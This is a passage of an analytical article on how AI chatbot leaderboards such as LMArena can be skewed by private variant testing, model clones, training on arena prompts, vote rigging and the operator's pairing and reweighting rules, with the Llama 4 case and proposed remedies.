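which gives 17.7 points for 50 copies. LMArena's own analysis of the same case found about 11 points. The formula is an approximation that runs high for numbers like these. The exact average for the best of 50 normally distributed scores is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, so the two sides were closer than their exchange suggests.

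For variants that differ, Singh and colleagues replace $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ with $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$ and call the whole gain a bias. It does not vanish, they point out, even with unlimited votes. The reason it doesn't vanish is that most of it isn't luck. A variant can come first because it was lucky or because voters really prefer it, and the share of the gain due to luck is

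$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

The table uses the exact averages, with 3,000 votes per variant. The last two columns are for a true spread of 20 points, which Singh and colleagues use as an example.

| Variants tested | Gain if identical (all luck) | Gain if true quality varies by 20 points | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
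| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

So if Meta's 27 variants had differed by this much, the best would have been expected to score 42 points above the average, and about 38 of those points would have reflected a real difference. LMArena argued in its defence that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair point, but "best" here means best liked by the site's voters.

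In another simulation, Singh and colleagues compare a weaker family of models, whose developer tests many variants, with a stronger family, whose developer submits one model without testing. The weaker family can finish higher. When that happens, the winning model isn't overrated, but the leaderboard no longer shows which developer builds better models on average.

### Why fresh votes help

The luck in a private test fades once the chosen model is public. If the operator keeps the $n_{\text{old}}$ votes from the test and adds $n_{\text{new}}$ fresh ones, the average amount of luck left in the score is

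$$\text{initial luck} \times \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose a developer picks the best of 50 identical copies after 3,000 votes each. Luck initially inflates the chosen copy's score by 14 points. This falls to 7 points after 3,000 additional votes and to about 1.4 after 27,000 additional votes. If the operator discarded the original votes, luck would immediately stop inflating the score on average.

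LMArena relied on this argument when it announced a "provisional" label. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the winner's score would carry the label until it had 2,000 fresh votes. This threshold was rather low, since about 9 of the 14 points in the example would remain when the label came off. A developer also gets much of its publicity on release day, when luck inflates the score most.

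The advantage from public clones fades more slowly than the advantage from a lucky private test. The leaderboard shows all the copies, so their owner never has to commit to one, and whichever is luckiest at the moment counts as the owner's best model. The advantage therefore shrinks only as fast as the standard error. When each copy has ten times as many votes, public clones keep about 32% of the original advantage, while a model chosen once from a private test keeps 10%. Fresh votes are thus a good remedy for a lucky private test but only a partial one for clones, though clones are more visible.

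They don't help against the real differences in the table. A limit on variants would help, and Singh and colleagues suggested three at a time. They also proposed keeping every tested variant visible, which would show readers that a model was the best of 27 but would not lower its score.

### What a developer learns from its prompts

Private variants also give a developer more data, because a developer that serves a model through its own interface receives every prompt users send to that model. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

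Those prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on such data. They trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter base model in the same way, except that data from arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture. Another language model then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena.

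| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which equals about 200 points on the leaderboard's scale, far more than any gain from lucky copies. Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed benchmark with an automated judge and no human votes, so we can't conclude anything certain about the live ranking from the result. LMArena is right that 200 points would be too much to infer. Still, the arena's own team built ArenaHard, and the benchmark's rankings correlate very closely with those from human votes. A better objection is that the comparison starts from a model with no arena data. Serious competitors already have some, including the battles LMArena has published, so a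 few thousand more prompts would presumably help them less.

Any gain of this kind is permanent, because the model itself has changed. The developer can get it without choosing a winner from its variants, or even looking at their scores.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025, shortly after Meta released Llama 4, users noticed that the version on the leaderboard was not the one they could download. On 8 April, the leaderboard's operator confirmed that Meta had customised the ranked model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operator said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The operator also published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

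Singh and colleagues link the episode to private testing in the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They no longer name the developer, but write that it tested 27 private variants before making a single model public in second place. Nobody outside Meta knows how much of that position came from choosing among the variants and how much from customising the model. The two probably went together, since a developer that tunes a model for voters needs votes to see whether the tuning works.

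New votes could not have corrected this, because they would have gone to the customised model and confirmed that people liked its answers. The score was misleading because readers took it to describe the released version, so the operator had to test that version separately.

### Voters who throw the match

None of these cases involves a thrown match. A model in a blind arena can't deliberately lose to another from the same developer, but dishonest voters could produce the same result if they could recognise the models behind the anonymous answers. Several research teams have shown that recognising them is feasible, often with high accuracy.

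Such voters would have little reason to wait for two siblings to meet. Suppose a developer owns 27 of 427 models and all pairs are equally common. Its favourite then appears in one battle in 214, but meets a sibling in only about one in 3,500. A rigged win against an outsider is worth about as much as one against a sibling, so the voters would do better to support the favourite against everyone.

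That is still slow. By the earlier formula, with 100 votes per pair, raising the favourite by 15 points takes about 900 extra wins. If the favourite would have won half of its battles anyway, the voters have to cast about 1,800 votes for it, and they would go through nearly 400,000 battles to encounter it that often. A newly added model is easier to help because it has few votes so far and the operator shows new models more often.

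*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that voters can raise a model's rank faster by rigging every battle, including those between two other models, than by rigging only the battles their favourite is in. A vote against a rival lowers the rival's score, which can help a favourite just behind it. The study used 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models and did not touch the live site. It cites an earlier study, led by Yangsibo Huang, in which voters who helped only their favourite needed more than 10,000 battles to move a low-ranked model up one place, and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

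With 20,000 extra votes, voters who rigged only the battles in which their favourite appeared raised it about four places, while those who rigged every battle raised it about ten. The second method still raised the favourite five or six places when it appeared in none of the rigged battles, and four to six places when the voters could identify the models in only half of the battles. Another 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place.

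Most of these models were weak. The average target started at about 92nd out of 129, where a few points can move a model several places. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and 23,000 votes, where a trained classifier had to recognise the models, the average gain was three to five places.

In November 2026 Fleisig and colleagues repeated the exercise on the same 100,000 votes and 55 models that they used to test copies. With up to 10,000 rigged votes, the most successful target rose by 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had appeared in more battles.

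The number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. The 2% of votes that raised a model two or three places would therefore be about 185,000 votes on Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026. Fleisig and colleagues expect the smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, to be about as vulnerable as their own dataset.

They also tested a method in which a model's supporters vote honestly but write prompts in a language or subject where it does unusually well. Extra battles in Hungarian, for example, raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. As few as 500 prompts changed some ranks. Combining this method with added copies of a helpful opponent raised one model by 45 places, though only nine models rose by more than ten. A developer could use this method without recognising any model, and an operator would struggle to distinguish its supporters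 from ordinary Hungarian-speaking users.

Rankings near the top can be fragile even without manipulation. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most affected the order, removed them and refitted the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change the leading model in one set of Chatbot Arena data. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, so this doesn't measure how much effort rigging would take, but it does show that the lead was small enough for a tiny number of votes to decide it. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, were considerably more stable.

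### Defences, and the missing case

Min and colleagues told the operator about the weakness in September 2024 and tried out three defences:

- **Suspending users who keep casting the same vote.** This removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of rigging, in which voters abstain unless their favourite appears.
- **Testing whether a user's votes look like those of ordinary users.** This caught several kinds of rigging. A small change in the voters' behaviour cut the detection rate to 20%, however, and cost them less than 15% of their gain.
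- **Discarding votes that contradict a clear favourite.** Voters who rigged every battle still gained six or seven places under the strictest setting, compared with about ten without the filter.

The last defence has a drawback that the simulation doesn't measure. If one model beats another 70% of the time, 30% of honest votes go the other way, and a filter that throws them out makes the stronger model look unbeatable. Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in, watching for people whose votes always help one model, and making it harder to skip battles. They would give each language or subject a fixed weight to counter slanted prompts. Leaving out votes between siblings would do almost nothing against rigged votes, which work just as well in battles with other developers' models.

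There is no documented case of a developer rigging votes, either between its own models or against its rivals, though simulations show how it could rig them against rivals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Singh and colleagues did not look for dishonest voting. They explain that they could not have done so properly, since the operator filters suspicious votes out of the data it releases. Fleisig and colleagues also used released data. Nobody seems to have repeated the search for private variants since March 2025, so the best public count of how many models developers test in secret is more than a year and a half old.

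## What the operator's choice of pairings can do

After developers choose which models to enter, only the operator decides which ones play each other. Since 2009, computer scientists have studied this power in knockouts as the tournament fixing problem, which is whether an organiser who knows the result of every possible match can arrange the draw so that a chosen entrant wins.

### Arranging a bracket for a favourite

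Suppose the organiser of an eight-entrant knockout wants Ash to win. Ash beats Birch, Cedar and Dogwood but loses to the other four. These other results matter:

- Elm beats everyone except Cedar.
- Cedar loses to Fir, Hazel and Larch.
- Birch beats Fir and Hazel but loses to Larch.
- Dogwood loses to Elm, Fir, Hazel and Larch.
- Hazel beats Larch, and Larch beats Fir.

A champion needs three wins, so Ash must meet exactly the three entrants it can beat. That happens in only one of the 315 possible draws:

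| Round | Matches, winner first |
|---|---|
| First round | Ash–Dogwood, Cedar–Elm, Birch–Fir, Hazel–Larch |
| Semi-finals | Ash–Cedar, Birch–Hazel |
| Final | Ash–Birch |

Elm, by far the strongest entrant, loses in the first round to the only opponent that can beat it. Ash has a 0.3% chance of winning the title under a random draw, but an organiser who picks the draw can raise that to 100%.

Finding such a draw can take a lot of computation in a large field. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The best general algorithm takes roughly twice as long for each extra entrant. The problem is easier if the favourite can beat only a few opponents. Either the field is then small enough to search or the favourite has no chance, because winning a 64-entrant bracket takes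 six wins. The paper also gives an efficient method for a favourite that loses to only a few opponents. It relies on a proof that if any draw works, there is one that eliminates at least one of those opponents in every round until none are left. But *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can stay hard even if ignoring a single result would take the favourite out of every circle of defeats.

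This difficulty protects few real contests. Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015), in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, prove that an entrant with the most wins always has a winning draw, and that an organiser can find it quickly. The same is true of many weaker entrants. Call an entrant a king if, for every rival, it beats either that rival or someone who beats that rival. A king that beats at least half the field always has a winning draw. With fewer wins, it still has one if the entrants that beat it can be split into three groups:

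- The first group has fewer members than the number of entrants the king beats.
- Each member of the second group loses to at least $\log_2 n$ of the entrants the king beats, where $n$ is the size of the field.
- Each member of the third group beats no more entrants than the king does.

The organiser uses the entrants that the king beats to eliminate the ones that beat the king. In the first round, it makes as many of these pairings as it can and gives the king an opponent that the king beats. Kim and colleagues show that the same conditions hold among the survivors, so the organiser can repeat this until the king wins the final.

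In a large field, a few upsets are enough to give every entrant a winning draw, meaning a bracket in which that entrant wins the tournament. Kim and colleagues consider entrants in a fixed order of strength, where the weaker side wins each match with probability $p$. If $p$ is at least some constant times $\ln n / n$, every entrant very probably has a winning draw. Ignoring the constant, $\ln n / n$ is 6.5% for 64 entrants and 0.7% for 1,024. Many sports restrict the draw by keeping the top seeds apart until late rounds. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2022), in *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds*, found that some guarantees for individual entrants fail under seeding rules, but that every entrant probably still has a winning draw at the same level of upsets.

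Seeding by past results prevents the organiser from choosing the draw. But according to *A paradox of tournament seeding* (2020), the usual seeding methods can reward a team for losing, though the team could rarely foresee this, and there is a simple way to fix them.

All these results assume that the organiser knows who would win each match, which is more realistic for a chess knockout between AI models than for a knockout where a single vote decides each match.

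The one-third limit on what a pair can gain depends on the draw being random, because the proof limits only the share of draws that are harmful. If the organiser of the earlier four-entrant example makes Ash and Cedar meet in the first round, their owner can gain the whole title by fixing that match. An organiser who sided with the owner could instead pair either of them with Dogwood in the first round, and the owner would win the title without fixing a match.

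### Arena's pairing rules

An arena operator can't knock anyone out, but it chooses a new pair for every battle. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 sets out how:

- At least one model in every battle is publicly available.
- At least 20% of battles are between two publicly available models.
- Public models are typically all equally likely to appear, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and user experience".
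- Arena reweights the votes, so that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased".

Arena's April version listed more frequent battles for new or leading models as an example of an adjustment. The October version drops the example but keeps all four rules.

Under the first rule, two unreleased models never meet, so a developer with 27 private variants can't have them lose to one another. But an unreleased model can meet its developer's public models, and those public models can meet each other. Neither version has a rule about pairing models from the same developer.

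The 20% rule also allows many private tests. If Arena had 200 public models and 20 private ones in rotation, and put a private model in the full 80% of battles allowed, each private model would appear in 4% of battles and each public one in 0.6%. A developer with several private variants could collect far more prompts than a rival with only public models.

Arena appears to count votes between siblings like any others. Its changelog lists filters for duplicate prompts, leaked identities and users with anomalous voting patterns, but none for battles between two models from one developer. Since October 2025, Arena has removed battles in which a model meets itself, which can happen when the site briefly serves one model through two connections. Two identical copies with different names would pass this filter. The ownership term that Arena added in May 2026 corrects a different bias and doesn't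 remove votes between siblings. The example input that LMArena published with its ranking code has columns for the two model names and the winner, but none for the developer.

Battles against models that don't appear on the leaderboard also affect the scores. Arena explained this in August 2025, using retired models as its example, but didn't mention private test models. If battles against private models also count, a developer could have one lose to its public favourite and then withdraw it, leaving no low score on the leaderboard. The private model would still have to lose selectively, which is difficult when its opponent is anonymous.

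### How evenly the operator sampled in 2025

The only outside measurement of Arena's pairings is from early 2025. For each developer, Singh and colleagues looked for the highest share of a day's battles that any one of its models reached between January and March:

| Developer | Highest daily share for one model |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

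Around that time, 205 of the 243 public models hardly appeared in battles any more. If the other 38 had shared the battles equally, each would have been in about 5% of them.

These maximums exaggerate the usual rates. The researchers' script recorded about 150 battles a day for roughly 40 days. If a model's true share were 25%, its highest daily share would reach about 33% by chance alone. But chance can't explain a tenfold difference between developers.

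LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models. That would explain much of the gap, but it doesn't fit well with LMArena's December 2024 policy. According to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised in that policy to keep the sampling rate consistent across models.

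The two sides also disagreed about the share of battles that went to open models. LMArena put it at 40.9% and objected that the audit had reported 8.8%. In the revised audit, fully open-source models have 8.9% and models with downloadable weights have another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%. That is close to LMArena's figure, so most of the disagreement was about which models to count as open.

The operator's own researchers had proposed a more principled way to choose pairs. Under the active sampling rule of Chiang and colleagues, the chance of picking a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the margin of error of its win rate. If a pair has $n$ votes and its results have standard deviation $\sigma$, that is

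$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n+1}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\,n^{3/2}}.$$

Active sampling is eight times as likely to choose a pair with 25 votes as an equally uncertain pair with 100. In simulations based on 213,576 real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than active sampling to estimate the win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. Since a leaderboard ranks by score, active sampling has little practical benefit.

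Singh and colleagues saw no evidence in 2025 that Arena used this rule, and urged Arena to adopt it. Although the rule ignores developers' names, it would favor a developer that kept entering new copies, because each new model would start with few votes and so get extra battles and prompts.

### Whether reweighting keeps the scores unbiased

Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by 1 divided by the probability of drawing its pair, so a pair that comes up three times as often as the others has the same total influence as each of them. In July 2025, the operator announced an "improved" scheme of this kind, which weights battles inversely to how often their pairing appears. The scores are "unbiased" in the sense that, with enough votes, they match what the site would get if every pair met equally often.

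If voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, uneven pairing makes some scores less precise but doesn't bias them, so the scores don't need this correction. It matters when voters don't fit the model or someone has rigged the votes.

In the earlier 70–30 circle, Ash beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar, Cedar beats Ash, and all three tie if every pair meets equally often. If the operator shows Ash and Birch together three times as often as each of the other pairs, Ash plays three-quarters of its battles against Birch, the opponent it beats. Ash then wins 60% of its votes, Cedar 50% and Birch 40%.

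| How often the pairs meet | Ash's lead over Birch, in points | Ash's lead over Cedar, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Ash–Birch three times as often | 81 | 40 |
| The same, with reweighting | 0 | 0 |
| Ash–Cedar never, the others equally often | 147 | 294 |
| The same, with reweighting | 147 | 294 |

Reweighting removes the 81-point lead. It has no effect in the last case, because there are no votes between Ash and Cedar to reweight. Ash ends up 294 points ahead of Cedar, which would beat it 70% of the time. Arena's claim therefore holds only if every pair has some minimum chance of meeting, a condition Chiang and colleagues state in their paper.

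The same correction limits what a developer can gain from thrown matches. Suppose all models are equally good, and a developer's favourite wins every vote against one sibling. Let $p$ be the share of each sibling's votes that comes from battles between the two. The favourite's score rises by some amount $x$, the sibling's falls by $x$, and the outsiders' scores stay at zero. The gap is $x$ against outsiders and $2x$ against the sibling, so with the same straight-line approximation as before, the fitted share of votes that the favourite wins is

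$$(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{4}\right) + p\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2x}{4}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1+p)\,x}{4}.$$

Its actual share is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$x = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

With equal pairing among $m$ models, $p$ is $1/(m-1)$ and the gain is $2/m$, as before. If the siblings meet $f$ times as often as any other pair, the gain is

$$\frac{2f}{m - 2 + 2f}.$$

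For a field of 200 models, this gives:

| How often the siblings meet | Gain without reweighting, in points | Gain with reweighting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as often as other pairs | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| As often as other pairs | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ten times as often | 16 | 1.7 |

An operator could easily oversample siblings without meaning to. Suppose a site with 427 models shows each of its ten leading models ten times as often as the rest. Two leaders then meet about 70 times as often as they would under equal pairing. If they are siblings and one deliberately loses every vote, the other gains nearly 7 points without reweighting, compared with 0.8 under equal pairing or with reweighting.

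Reweighting would also cancel the effect of pairing siblings less often, as an operator worried about collusion might do. It would give each of the few votes between siblings more influence, restoring the developer's full gain with only a tenth as many rigged votes.

### Missing pairs, extra entries and noise

Some pairs of models never meet on a real arena, because private models don't face each other and new models don't face retired ones. The Bradley-Terry model ranks such pairs through shared opponents, which works only if the comparisons connect the whole field. Singh and colleagues cite a 1957 proof that the best-fitting scores are finite and unique if and only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has won at least one vote against the other. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that even a connected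 field can have unstable scores if few pairs have met.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of restricting pairings, using seven models and 2,000 battles. The ranking was correct when all pairs could meet, but four models came out in the wrong order when the operator allowed only some pairings. The simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so more votes would have corrected the order, unless the pairings split the models into groups that never met each other.

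Their other simulation is more worrying because collecting more votes wouldn't fix the problem. It has four models and two kinds of task, and users gradually move from the first task to the second. One model, for example, beats another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking because old results against it still counted in the remaining models' scores. An operator can therefore affect a ranking by deciding when to retire a model. Under Arena's policy, a newer model in the same series can be a reason to retire an older one, so developers also have some influence over the timing.

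Reweighting also doesn't control who enters. It gives every pair of entries the same influence, so a copy counts as a full opponent even if it has few votes. In the 70–30 circle, Ash's owner could still take the lead by adding copies of Birch.

Giving all opponents equal influence also makes the scores noisier. Suppose a model has 190 votes against each of half its opponents and 10 against each of the others. Equal weighting makes the standard error of its score about 2.3 times as large as in an unweighted fit. The operator reported wider confidence intervals after the change in July 2025, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model. The added noise helps developers with clones, because their gain from luck grows in proportion to the standard error. Arena's rank spread shows readers the extra uncertainty, but a lucky copy can still be listed first.

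Even with perfectly balanced pairings, a ranking estimates only how often people prefer a model's answers, which can differ from how good those answers are on average. *AnyRank* (2026) illustrates the difference with three ways of controlling a robot. The first earns a reward of 1 in 30% of trials and 0 in the rest, the second earns 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, and the third always earns 0.85. The third has the highest average, but the second beats it in 70% of trials. A Bradley-Terry ranking therefore puts the second on top, and more data only reduces the uncertainty about that order. Open-ended chat usually has no such reward to measure, so an arena has little choice but to rely on preferences.

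### Remedies

The operator can counter fixed matches by dropping votes between siblings, as described earlier. Not pairing siblings at all would be even better, since users' votes could then go to other battles. Pairing them less often isn't enough if the operator reweights votes. The rule would have to cover private models if their battles count towards public scores.

Dropping these votes removes honest results along with rigged ones. If Ash and Cedar are siblings in the 70–30 circle, ignoring their battles produces the last case in the table, with Ash far in front. The distortion is serious in a field of three but tiny on a large board. With 427 equally good models, leaving out a sibling that beats the favourite 70% of the time raises the favourite by only 0.3 points.

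Limiting entries would do more against clones. With ten equally good developers, one that copies its model would have a 25% chance of first place under a limit of three entries each, compared with 53% if it could enter ten copies. Singh and colleagues proposed such a limit for private variants and argued that it should apply to each developer as a whole, because an operator can't verify the type or size of a model that it can access only through the developer's interface. But a strict limit on public entries would keep distinct models off the board and give developers a reason to enter models through other companies.

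A less strict option would be to give each developer a fixed number of battles to divide among its models. Developers could then no longer collect more prompts by entering more models, but luck would affect scores more. If two copies of a model split the votes that one would get, each copy's standard error is about 1.4 times as large. The higher-scoring copy then scores, on average, 0.80 of the original standard error above their true quality, compared with 0.56 if each copy had a full set of votes.

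Publishing the pairing probabilities would let outsiders check whether the operator samples and reweights as it says, though it wouldn't prevent manipulation. Singh and colleagues suggested publishing quarterly figures for how often each pair of models had met. A complete record of votes would be more useful, because anyone could count the pairings, fit the scores with and without votes between siblings, and look for models whose scores changed by more than chance would explain.

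LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which Arena has since replaced, promised to release that record from July 2025 by sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names. Both 2026 versions of the policy promise only "a fraction of the data", though they still say anyone can audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can use a fraction to test the ranking code, but they can't reproduce the published scores or tell how often two models from the same developer met.
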